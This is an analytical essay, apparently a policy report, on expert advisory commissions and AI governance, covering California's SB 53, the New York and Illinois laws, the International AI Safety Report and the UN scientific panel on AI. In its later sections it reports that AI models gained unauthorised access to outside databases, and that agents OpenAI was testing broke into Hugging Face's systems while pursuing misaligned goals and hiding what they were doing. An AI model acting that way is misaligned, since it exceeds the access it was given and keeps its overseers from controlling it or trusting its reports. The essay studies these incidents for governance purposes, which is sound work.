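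Tobacco companies publicly emphasised doubt about the harms of smoking even though their own research had confirmed them. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on packets. A legal settlement in 1998 eventually cost the companies an estimated $200–240 billion over 25 years. ExxonMobil's scientists modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. In both industries, the companies knew the most about the risks and had strong reasons not to disclose them.

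Some commenters thought the comparison unfair because AI companies already publish safety frameworks and test results. The team replied that it was not attributing the same motives to them, and that only time would show whether they kept their public promises. The choice of cases is a bigger weakness. The team also described pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, where regulation worked well, but no case in which early regulation did more harm than good. The examples show that hidden risks can do great harm, but not how often early regulation is worthwhile.

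They also support outside checks more strongly than they support disclosure. A tobacco company required to publish its own account of the risks could have used it to cast more doubt on them. The team made much the same point, writing that transparency alone was insufficient, and summed up its approach as "trust but verify".

### From principles to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, in progress. When the state senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025, its main provisions protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. On 9 July he added disclosure and incident reporting provisions, which he said drew on the experts' recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Lawmakers weakened the bill in August and September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

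| Subject | Experts' advice | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security practices | Companies should disclose risks, safeguards and test results | Adopted: large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments |
| Training data and effects on society | Companies should disclose more about both | Left out, though a 2024 law covers some training data |
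| Outside verification | Independent assessment, with legal protection for researchers | Mostly left out: developers must only describe how they use outside evaluators |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering dangers that break no law, and people who are not employees | Partly adopted: covers catastrophic dangers, but only for employees in safety roles |
| Incidents | Compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, with a narrow definition at first | Adopted, with a very narrow definition |
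| Which companies to cover | Avoid general measures of company size, and don't use computing power alone | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Keeping the thresholds current | Let officials update or replace them | Weakened: a state department recommends changes each year |

The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The July draft counted any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as a critical incident, but the signed law counts it only if somebody is hurt or killed. A thief can use stolen weights to train away a model's safeguards, so a warning issued after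 somebody is hurt may come too late.

The experts had advised against measures like the revenue threshold because small companies, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build influential models. Lawmakers included it to spare smaller firms the paperwork, but acknowledged in the act that these firms' models might become dangerous and that California might then need another law.

An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the sponsors' letter in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) summary. Under the final law, the state's technology department can only recommend that the legislature change it. Officials could have adjusted the threshold in months, but changing it may now take a year or more.

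### How the audits disappeared

The July bill also required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote, according to a California Legislature analysis. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener's office could not say who had asked for particular edits.

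The experts listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing as three main ways to increase transparency. The legislature repeated that sentence almost word for word in the act's opening findings but left out third-party evaluations (GovBuddy, *SB 53*).

Other changes made the law harder to enforce. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see unredacted safety plans. Under SB 53, companies can redact trade secrets if they explain why, and officials have no right to inspect what was redacted. Lawmakers also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

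The experts had made the audits easy to drop by not saying who should audit a company, how often, or what should happen if the company failed. They called outside assessment essential, but wrote mostly about protecting independent researchers, whom companies can ban from their services for testing models without permission. Commenters had warned that there were few qualified evaluators and no agreed standards. Warnock's committee had described its licensing body in enough detail for Parliament to create it, but California's lawmakers had no such plan for auditing.

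The law provides some ways to check on companies. They must not make false statements about catastrophic risk, must keep unredacted documents for five years, and must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. However, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that nobody routinely verifies compliance. The state can act when a journalist or whistleblower gives it a reason to, but otherwise it mostly has to trust what companies tell it.

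### Changed minds or political cover?

Newsom had accepted the need for safety protocols before he appointed the experts. The leading AI companies had also promised, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish safety frameworks. SB 53 made this promise a legal duty, but left out the most contentious parts of SB 1047, such as the audits and the new state board. There is little sign that the experts persuaded Newsom to accept anything he had previously refused.

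Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 applies to SB 53 as well. Both cover only the largest models, regardless of how risky a particular use is. If that objection had been decisive in 2024, he should have vetoed the second bill too. The more important difference is probably that SB 53 required much less of companies. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called its approach "very light-touch", and Newsom said that it "does a little, not enough".

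Companies' reactions are also weak evidence that the report persuaded them, because a weaker bill would have met less resistance even without an expert report. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 and gave technical help. OpenAI asked that companies following federal or international frameworks be treated as complying, Google took no public position, and Meta started a political fund to resist regulation. The senate's analysis listed only eight organisations against the bill.

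The report's main political contribution was to let both men compromise after the failed bill without losing face. Newsom could sign a law on frontier AI without admitting that his veto was a mistake, because he now had the expert analysis he had asked for. Wiener could drop his most controversial demands and present the smaller bill as the experts' advice. When Newsom signed it, Wiener thanked him for convening the group (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener's amendments.

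This worked partly because Newsom had indicated in his veto message what kind of law he might accept, and Wiener was willing to try again. The final report also arrived three months before the legislature's last votes. But once the experts had delivered it, the governor had the most power in the negotiations, because he could veto this bill too. The three co-leads said at the signing that SB 53 "moves us towards" their principles, but they did not mention the missing audits.

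So the report probably made a deal quicker and easier to reach without greatly changing its terms. Bommasani and colleagues noted that legislators in New York and Illinois were already considering bills that would require published safety protocols, which suggests the idea would have reached California anyway.

### Industry ties and missing rules

The federal AI commission had faced criticism because its members included technology executives. None of the California report's co-leads worked for the companies that SB 53 would cover, but Li had founded an AI start-up, World Labs, and Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a follow-up whose lead writer also co-led the writing of the 2025 report, discloses the move.

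The California Report on Frontier AI Policy compares AI with tobacco and oil, and recommends outside checks that lawmakers later removed after talks that included companies. This is evidence against the suspicion that it was written to protect the industry. The job Cuéllar took afterwards doesn't show what he thought in 2025. Still, advisers who may want to work for the companies they write about have a reason to avoid offending them. A waiting period before taking such jobs would reduce this problem.

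Li's background also made her more useful as an adviser. She had publicly opposed SB 1047, so by Calvert's reasoning her support for disclosure should have reassured people who feared regulation. But companies had already promised much of this disclosure, so a sceptic could easily support it. It would have been more informative if she had backed compulsory audits.

Critics of the draft also complained that it offered broad guidance instead of specific rules. General principles were easier for Newsom and Wiener to agree on, but they made it hard to tell when the law had departed from the experts' advice. The law's supporters reply that specific rules would be premature. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, described transparency requirements as "evidence-generating policy" for a technology whose harms nobody can yet predict. Reason Foundation's *California’s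 AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room for experiment and lets the state base later rules on demonstrated risks. These are good reasons to begin with disclosure, but they also strengthen the case for audits, because unchecked disclosures are poor evidence.

### New York and Illinois

In 2025 New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences, let officials read most redacted material, and required companies to report incidents that increased the risk of serious harm even if nobody was hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with the exact wording of California's law. Legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). New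 York's deadline for reporting incidents, for example, is 72 hours.

Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The San Francisco Public Press reported that on 8 January 2026, as the act's sponsors were undoing many of its provisions, Newsom boasted that New York had "adopted our approach". The experts therefore influenced New York mainly through SB 53, and that influence helped to weaken a stronger bill, though they had not asked for this. Once California had a law that its governor could present as expert-backed, Hochul had a ready-made alternative to her own legislature's proposal.

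Illinois went further than California or New York with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. In the follow-up, Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. That is plausible for the disclosure rules, but SB 53 has no audit requirement. Illinois legislators were already considering annual audits when the California team wrote its report, so they probably did not get the idea from California.

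### SB 53 in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and there is still little public evidence of how well it works. Incident reports are confidential, and the state will not publish its first anonymised summary of them until 2027. The state's technology department must make its first recommendations for updating the law by 1 January 2027.

In January 2026, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* concluded that SB 53 requires companies to disclose their intentions but not to show that their safeguards work. Ziosi and the other writers, several of whom worked on the original report, are more positive, calling it a "critical first step". But they want a stronger system of outside evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and preparation for AI that automates its own development.

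They note that during SB 53's first year models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The law does not necessarily require companies to report such events. If a model breaks into a database without injuring anyone or causing catastrophic damage, the company has to report it only if the model deceived it to get around the developer's controls, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. A low number of reported incidents in 2027 would therefore not show that few serious ones had happened.

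California has begun to deal with the shortage of auditors. In September 2026, lawmakers passed two bills to certify independent auditors, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. The registry of auditors must be fully working by January 2029, a year after Illinois's audit requirement begins. The bills do not require an audit of any model.

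## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

Two international groups, the one that writes the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, now assess the evidence on AI without setting out to recommend policies. The experts who advised California's governor did recommend policies, though they would not back a particular bill. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, chairs the first group and co-chairs the second. Both resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but neither has adopted its most distinctive rule, that governments must agree on every line of a report's summary.

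### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988 to sum up research on climate change for governments. For each report, the secretariat invites member governments and other organisations to nominate experts, as *Order of scientific assessment* explains. The IPCC's elected leadership then chooses the authors.

Outside experts review the first draft of an IPCC report. Experts and governments both review the second, together with an early version of the summary for policymakers, and governments comment in writing on the final version. The Sixth Assessment Report received 206,478 comments, according to *How does the IPCC review process work?* (IPCC, 2024). Its authors had to write a response to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC publishes the responses.

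Governments then endorse each part of the report differently, as the IPCC (2024) explains in *How does the IPCC approve reports?* They discuss the summary line by line with the authors until they agree. They go through the synthesis report, which combines the findings of several reports, section by section. They accept the long underlying chapters as a whole, without negotiating the wording. Governments therefore have the most control over the summary, which ministers and journalists are most likely to read.

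This gives the summary unusual authority, because a government that has agreed to a sentence can't easily call it alarmist at the next climate talks. *The Politics of Approval*, a study drawing on interviews with participants, describes how ideas pass back and forth between the IPCC and those talks. Few scientists had studied a 1.5°C limit on warming before negotiators put it into the 2015 Paris Agreement. The negotiators then invited the IPCC to report on it, and the report helped make 1.5°C an accepted target in research and diplomacy.

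Approval also gives poorer countries some influence over a text written mostly by people from rich countries. The United States, Germany and Britain supplied 34% of the people who drafted the summaries for the fifth and sixth assessments.

But approval is slow and makes the wording less direct. For the first assessment, in 1990, the scientist John Houghton brought a 40-page summary to the approval meeting, and delegates contested every line and sometimes every word. Another session on that assessment ended at four in the morning, a day late. The authors can refuse changes that contradict the underlying report, but sentences still become vaguer or disappear. When governments approved the most recent synthesis report, Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators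 Influenced the Final Text*.

An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, according to Tony Oweke in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. That would be far too slow for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, the tasks would become more than a thousand times longer in six years. Between yearly reports, they would still become three to eight times longer, depending on the rate.

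### The International AI Safety Report

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where political leaders asked for a shared base of evidence on advanced AI. An interim report followed in May 2024. The first full edition came out in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France, according to the UK government. The field was moving too fast for a yearly report, so the team then published shorter updates, followed by a second edition in February 2026.

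Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition of the International AI Safety Report with a team of more than 30 people and advice from over 100 experts. Countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also comment on the draft. The writers decide what to do with the feedback, so neither governments nor companies can block a sentence they dislike.

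An IPCC summary needs wording that every delegation can accept, whereas Bengio's team can set out a range of possibilities without asking anyone to endorse it. The team considers it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. A disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government that supported the work. This treats an uncertain subject honestly, but it gives little help to a minister who has to decide which of the three futures to prepare for.

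The 2026 edition names 29 countries that nominated advisers, along with the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the UN. The list names China, India, France, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Ukraine, but not the United States, whose companies build many of the leading models. It begins with the word "including", so the United States may have nominated someone without being named. Americans still had a large part in the work. The writing team included people from Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, among them Rishi Bommasani, who also worked on the California report.

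The International AI Safety Report assesses ways of managing risk without telling governments which ones to require. In their forewords to the 2026 edition, Britain's AI minister emphasised trust and prosperity, while his Indian counterpart wanted fair access to computing power and data. Neither had to commit to anything. A report on how to prepare for AGI would have to recommend policies, so agreement would be harder to reach.

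Britain has more influence than the other sponsors. Its AI Security Institute provides much of the secretariat, and the Crown owns the copyright. The writers had full discretion over the content, but the series depends heavily on the British government's continued support.

### Forty members and a vote

The UN panel has a broader mandate and a more formal link to governments. The General Assembly created it without a vote in August 2025, through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs when the panel sees a need, and limits the panel to civilian uses of AI.

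The secretary-general, António Guterres, chose 40 nominees from over 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

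The United States insisted on a recorded vote on the appointments in February 2026. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" and told the UN not to try to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, although the panel has no power to regulate and had not yet met or published anything. The promise not to prescribe policy did not win over the government with the most influence over the leading AI companies.

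Some supporters also had reservations. Britain asked the members to publish rules for writing reports and handling disagreements. Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian member's links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank, might be a conflict of interest.

Oweke, who represented a bloc of developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains that governments left the panel's rules of procedure out of the resolution because they could not agree on them. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member states decides such rules. Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN's bureaucracy, and Oweke writes that they were unwilling to put the UN's digital technology office in charge of the panel's secretariat. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, though the people who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. Oweke also doubts whether the panel can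 stay independent of large technology companies, since four of its members work mainly for American ones.

### A report in three months

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel postponed wider consultation with outside experts. The members declared a "broad consensus" and said that no member had to endorse every point.

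They covered much more than safety, including farming, jobs, children's rights and language. They estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. They also described translation errors in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia. Software had translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and, for one patient, intravenous "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

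The members also listed questions they could not answer with confidence, including whether time saved on individual tasks would add up to faster economic growth and how much AI increases the danger of a deliberately caused pandemic. Bengio is well known for warning about extreme risks from AI. By Calvert's reasoning, a sceptical minister learns little from another such warning, but more from Bengio's agreement that one of these risks is still poorly understood.

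In places the panel came close to giving advice. It called regular dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists "critical" and suggested the UN as a promising host. The proposal is mild, but it would expand the role of the UN, which created the panel.

### The brief on OpenAI's agents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published a brief on the incident by 21 September, which it summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them do so. It thought the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents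 to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. It warned that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

UN member governments seem very unlikely to all approve that sentence, especially the United States, where OpenAI is based. The panel also released the brief in time for the annual gathering of world leaders in New York, which several rounds of government review would have made impossible.

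This speed has a drawback, since the panel's briefs, as Oweke points out, get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, so readers have to rely more on the members' reputations. Four days after the brief came out, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. The panel could withstand such an allegation more easily if governments had checked the brief themselves.

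### A definition with no people in it

The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", but in 2023 it changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives". The EU's AI Act uses the newer phrase but describes AI systems as "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The UN panel described machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or designers.

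Salvaggio argues that this hides the people responsible for AI, and that governments will repeat the omission in their policies. He partly blames Bengio's concern with systems that behave in ways their designers did not expect, because he thinks focusing on what a system might do draws attention away from the people who built it that way.

The wording is careless, but Salvaggio probably overstates its effect. The panel offered it as a rough explanation, not as text for a law, and as he acknowledges, it wrote elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. A law can hold companies responsible even if its definition of AI does not mention them. The EU's AI Act does this by letting the Commission fine the providers of AI models.

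However, definitions spread, as the OECD's definition of AI did to the EU. Government review might have helped here, because officials whose laws already define AI would probably have asked why the panel had dropped terms they use.

### Citations without decisions

These two groups make no recommendations, so nobody can measure their influence by counting how many governments have implemented, as people do with Draghi's proposals. They have to influence policy by shaping the agenda, and the clearest signs of this so far are speeches, presentations and citations.

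When the panel's report came out, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, his technology envoy and the coordinator of the panel's secretariat, called its findings "independently verified, and impossible to set aside" in a UN press release. That was an exaggeration. The panel's job is to review existing research, and governments can set its findings aside because the resolution does not require anyone to reply. By contrast, Congress required the American defence secretary to respond to each of the AI commission's recommendations.

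The panel presented its report at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants called for a shift from abstract ethics to practical measures, but it mentions no decision based on the panel's findings.

The panel cited the International AI Safety Report on what both groups call the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Bengio helps to lead both groups, so the citation is little evidence of his influence on governments. Bengio and colleagues also noted that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn companies' voluntary safety practices into law. California is one, but its law grew out of Newsom's veto and promises companies had already made, so it is weak evidence that Bengio's team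 changed anyone's mind.

The UN panel has a formal but slow route to an official decision. Its next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The chairs of that Dialogue will then consult governments on shared priorities for a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. The General Assembly may also decide at that review whether the panel continues. Governments cannot edit the panel's reports, but their power to close it down may influence what its members write.

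### One body or two?

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in choosing people | Nominate authors | Nominate advisers | Appoint members through the General Assembly |
| Governments' control over the text | Approve the summary line by line | Advisers can comment | None |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | About a year | A year |
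| Subject | Climate change | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and effects of civilian AI |

A single scientific body on AI would have some advantages. Governments could not pick whichever report suited them, and officials in small countries would have less to read. Experts would also have to give up less of their time.

The case for keeping two bodies depends partly on how they divide the work. In 2026 Bengio's team dropped topics such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel. It kept a chapter on biological and chemical risks, of which the panel can cover only the non-military aspects.

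Two bodies are also harder to shut down than one. If Britain stopped supporting the Safety Report, the UN panel would remain, and if the General Assembly closed the panel, the Safety Report could continue. Merging them would probably lose some of their current support. The United States rejects the UN panel, but American companies and researchers contribute to the Safety Report. Many of the countries that voted for the panel are not among the 29 the Safety Report names.

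Agreement between two bodies should also be more convincing than one body's opinion, but only if they reach their conclusions separately. In the earlier example, one neutral expert's endorsement raised a minister's belief that a reform was worthwhile from 30% to 63%. A second, equally reliable expert who agreed after judging independently would raise it to 87%, while one who only repeated the first would leave it at 63%.

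The two AI bodies are closer to the second case than their separate names suggest. They review much of the same research, and one cites the other. Like Bengio, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf work on both, as members of the UN panel and senior advisers to the Safety Report. For now, two bodies are probably better than one, because neither has enough political support to replace the other. But their agreement would be more convincing if different people led them.

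## What the cases share, and what studies of many commissions found

The eight cases had different sponsors, subjects and results. In the table, ALPAC and Lighthill share a row because both told research funders to stop, and the two international scientific bodies share another.

| Case | Sponsor | Independent of whom | Who took part | Backing after delivery | Who had to act | Who bore the cost | Outcome |
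|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal, 1946 | US secretary of state | The army's bomb programme, mostly | Officials, scientists, executives | Moved to Baruch, who changed the plan | US Senate, Soviet Union | Both powers | US policy in three months, then deadlock |
| ALPAC, 1966; Lighthill, 1973 | Research funders | Active researchers | Researchers as witnesses, not authors | Funders agreed | The funders | Researchers | Less funding, though the funders already had doubts |
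| Warnock, 1984 | UK government | Any one profession or faith | Doctors, lawyers, a theologian, an embryologist | Divided Cabinet | Parliament | Scientists, and opponents of research | Law in 1990 |
| Pensions Commission, 2005 | Prime minister, chancellor, pensions secretary | The Treasury | Employers, unions, opposition parties, public | Prime minister for, chancellor against | Parliament | Workers, employers, taxpayers | Two acts by 2008 |
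| Draghi, 2024 | European Commission president | National governments | Mostly business | Commission for, governments divided | Commission, European Parliament, 27 governments | Governments, in money and vetoes | 16–30% carried out, with no transfer of power |
| NSCAI, 2021 | US Congress | The president | Technology executives, former officials | Armed Services committees | Congress, president, agencies | Taxpayers, and offices that would lose influence | Cheap reforms passed; most large sums did not |
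| California report, 2025 | Governor | AI companies, mostly | Academics; firms and campaigners through comments | Governor, for a lighter law | Legislature, governor | AI companies | Disclosure law without audits |
| AI Safety Report and UN panel, 2024–26 | Britain and partners; UN | Governments and firms, which cannot edit the text | Scientists, many of them government nominees | Many governments, but not the US for the UN panel | Nobody in particular | Nobody directly | Citations, no known decision |

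### Independence from whom?

The Pensions Commission is the best evidence that independence makes a report influential, because the Treasury's annoyance helped persuade outsiders that Adair Turner had not written what the chancellor wanted.

But Lighthill's survey damaged British AI research even though the council had steered him beforehand. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel have the best-protected texts of all the cases, and neither has led to a known government decision.

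Independence seems to matter mainly when a sponsor needs other people's consent. The council that commissioned Lighthill's report could cut grants whether or not outsiders thought him impartial. Tony Blair needed the support of unions, employers and eventually the Conservatives, who had little reason to trust a plan from his own office. It also matters whom the audience distrusts. The US National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) was unusually independent of the president, but its critics were worried about its independence from Google and Amazon.

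### Convening the people who can say no

Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi both consulted widely, but neither got any government to agree to give up a veto. Turner's commission included people who could find out what unions and employers would accept. In 1946 Acheson's committee got General Groves and his critics to support the same text, but nobody on it could speak for the Senate or Stalin.

Convening power therefore helps when it reaches the people who can block a plan. The exceptions, ALPAC and Lighthill, are consistent with this. Neither report had an author who was an active researcher in the field it reviewed, but this made no difference to the cuts, because researchers could protest them but not block them.

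### Backing that can deliver

Political leaders gave support in all four of these cases, but that was not enough when a plan also needed the consent of other governments. Blair spent hours each week on pensions, and Gavin Newsom signed a bill he could have vetoed. Ursula von der Leyen also backed Draghi, but she could not supply the consent his plan needed from 27 governments. President Truman's government adopted much of the 1946 plan but could not supply Stalin's consent.

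Of the plans that became law, Warnock's had the weakest backing. A divided Cabinet gave MPs a free vote six years after the report. Those six years helped the supporters of embryo research more than a committed minister would have.

### Four rival explanations

Other features of the cases, such as a sense of urgency, might explain the results just as well. Urgency fits Europe's progress on defence and some of the American money for chips. But it doesn't explain why the 1946 plan collapsed when few dangers could have seemed more pressing, or what happened with pensions, where the worst effects were decades away. Urgency seems to make governments act, but it doesn't make them agree on what to do.

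More of the cases fit the explanation that a report has influence when its sponsor already has the power to act on it. The research funders had that power, and most of the progress on Draghi's agenda came from steps the European Commission could take alone. But this explains speed better than eventual success, since the Warnock and Turner reports both needed legislation from Parliament and both got it. Congress commissioned the NSCAI and controlled the budget, yet still didn't provide most of the money the commission recommended.

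A plan's fate depends more on whether the people who would lose from it can stop it than on how soon or how heavily they would lose. The cuts to machine translation went ahead even though they hit a small group at once. No president created the White House technology council that the NSCAI wanted, though it would have cost very little. Still, plans are easier to accept when the losses come late or are spread thinly over many people. The higher pension age spared voters close to retirement, and the 14-day limit at first barely restricted scientists. Delay helps partly because it leaves fewer people with a reason to oppose the plan.

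A narrow aim, the last possible explanation for influence, fits only some of the cases. Warnock proposed a licensing body and a limit on embryo research, and Turner proposed a single bargain over pensions, while Draghi made hundreds of recommendations. But the Acheson–Lilienthal plan also had a single aim and was never adopted, and Lord Cockfield's long list of single-market measures largely succeeded. A short list makes a bargain easier to negotiate, but the parties still need a reason to want one.

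The explanation that best fits the evidence is that costly advice is adopted when those who might block it have agreed to it or lack the votes to stop it. This is nearly circular, but still useful, because a sponsor can list those people before choosing an author.

Eight cases can do little more than suggest this. Three conditions and four rival explanations, each either present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them.

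### Why famous reports mislead

Congress has set up more than 160 commissions since 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions*, but most people could name only one or two. A report usually becomes famous because a government acted on it or because its author was already famous, so comparing only famous reports can give a badly distorted picture of what makes reports influential.

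Suppose governments order 100 reports, 50 of them from famous authors and 50 from unknown ones, and act on 20% of each group. People later remember only the reports that led to action and the reports by famous authors. The 60 remembered reports are the 50 by famous authors, 10 of which led to action, and 10 by unknown authors, all of which led to action. Anyone who studied only those 60 would conclude that a famous author makes a report much less likely to be acted on, even though fame made no difference in this example.

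The eight cases include failures as well as successes, but all of them are remembered, so they could still give a distorted picture of what makes a commission influential. Studying every commission of a given kind, including the obscure ones, avoids this problem.

### Wolanin's ninety-nine commissions

Thomas Wolanin published the first systematic study of this sort in 1975, tracing how the government responded to 99 US presidential commissions. According to Tama's summary in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, the executive branch or Congress had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of them.

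That is a much better record than commissions' reputation for being ignored would suggest, but a commission counted as a success if the government acted on just one of its important recommendations. If each commission made ten important recommendations, and the government had an independent 7% chance of acting on each, about 52% of commissions would still meet that standard. Wolanin's finding is therefore compatible with governments ignoring most of what commissions recommend.

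The right standard for judging a commission also depends on its purpose. In 2004 the American political scientist Amy Zegart distinguished three kinds of presidential commission: those meant to win public support for a president's programme, those meant to give officials information, and those meant to build agreement among people with a stake in a policy. The number of recommendations enacted is a suitable measure for only some of them.

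### Fifty-one commissions on national security

Jordan Tama, also a political scientist, studied all 51 commissions that reported on American national security between 1981 and 2006. He counted only temporary advisory panels with at least one private citizen as a member. In *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), he tested whether a panel had more influence if it followed a crisis, if the executive branch created it, or if it had a narrow mandate. He also tested the rival idea that expertise determines a panel's influence.

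To measure influence, he checked whether the government had adopted a panel's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also asked 209 commissioners, staff and officials, in interviews, to rate a panel's impact on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). The median score was 2.95, according to *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of the book with Tama's reply. Scores ranged from 1.33 for a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces to 4.61 for the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001.

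Tama found that panels appointed after a disaster or scandal had the most influence. Panels that a president or Congress created in calm times to promote a policy usually changed little. Executive panels had more influence than congressional ones, which he attributes to faster appointments and less divided members. Panels with narrow mandates also had more influence than those with broad ones. Political credibility, meaning independence, stature and members from both parties, mattered more than specialist knowledge.

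His best example is a commission that few people expected to achieve anything. President George W. Bush appointed it in February 2004 to examine the intelligence failure on Iraq, days after the chief American weapons inspector told Congress that the country probably had no stockpiles of banned weapons. Bush mainly wanted to relieve the pressure on him in an election year. The commission's unanimous report made 74 proposals, and a White House adviser then met agency heads repeatedly to push them through. Within a year the FBI had a national security branch under the budgetary authority of the new director of national intelligence, although the FBI's director had opposed the idea.

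The White House had not considered such changes before the report, so this case passes the test of moving a government away from its earlier position. A senior official at the FBI, which had resisted the change, also told Tama that the commission had brought it about, which is better evidence than praise from a commissioner. The case also supports the point in *Expert knowledge and policymaking* (Christensen, 2020) that an expert whom a government appoints for symbolic reasons may still end up with a lot of influence.

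The scores are less reliable. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, notes that Tama had between two and twenty interviews for each commission, with a median of six. A panel on terrorism that reported in 2000 scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the next year and a half. A panel on the intelligence agencies scored lower, at 2.78, but Johnson thinks it brought about several useful changes that the public didn't see. He had worked for that panel, so he is hardly neutral, but a score based on a handful of interviews could easily change by 0.3, the difference between the two panels.

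The top-scoring commission also breaks two of Tama's three rules, since Congress created it and its mandate was broad. Tama explains this by arguing that how a panel does its work matters too. This commission's members agreed unanimously and then lobbied for their proposals long after it had closed.

### Adopted or carried out?

Zegart reached a gloomier conclusion about intelligence reform. She reviewed twelve major commissions and task forces from the period between 1991 and the September 11 attacks of 2001. Most had recommended similar changes, but the government had carried out very few of them.

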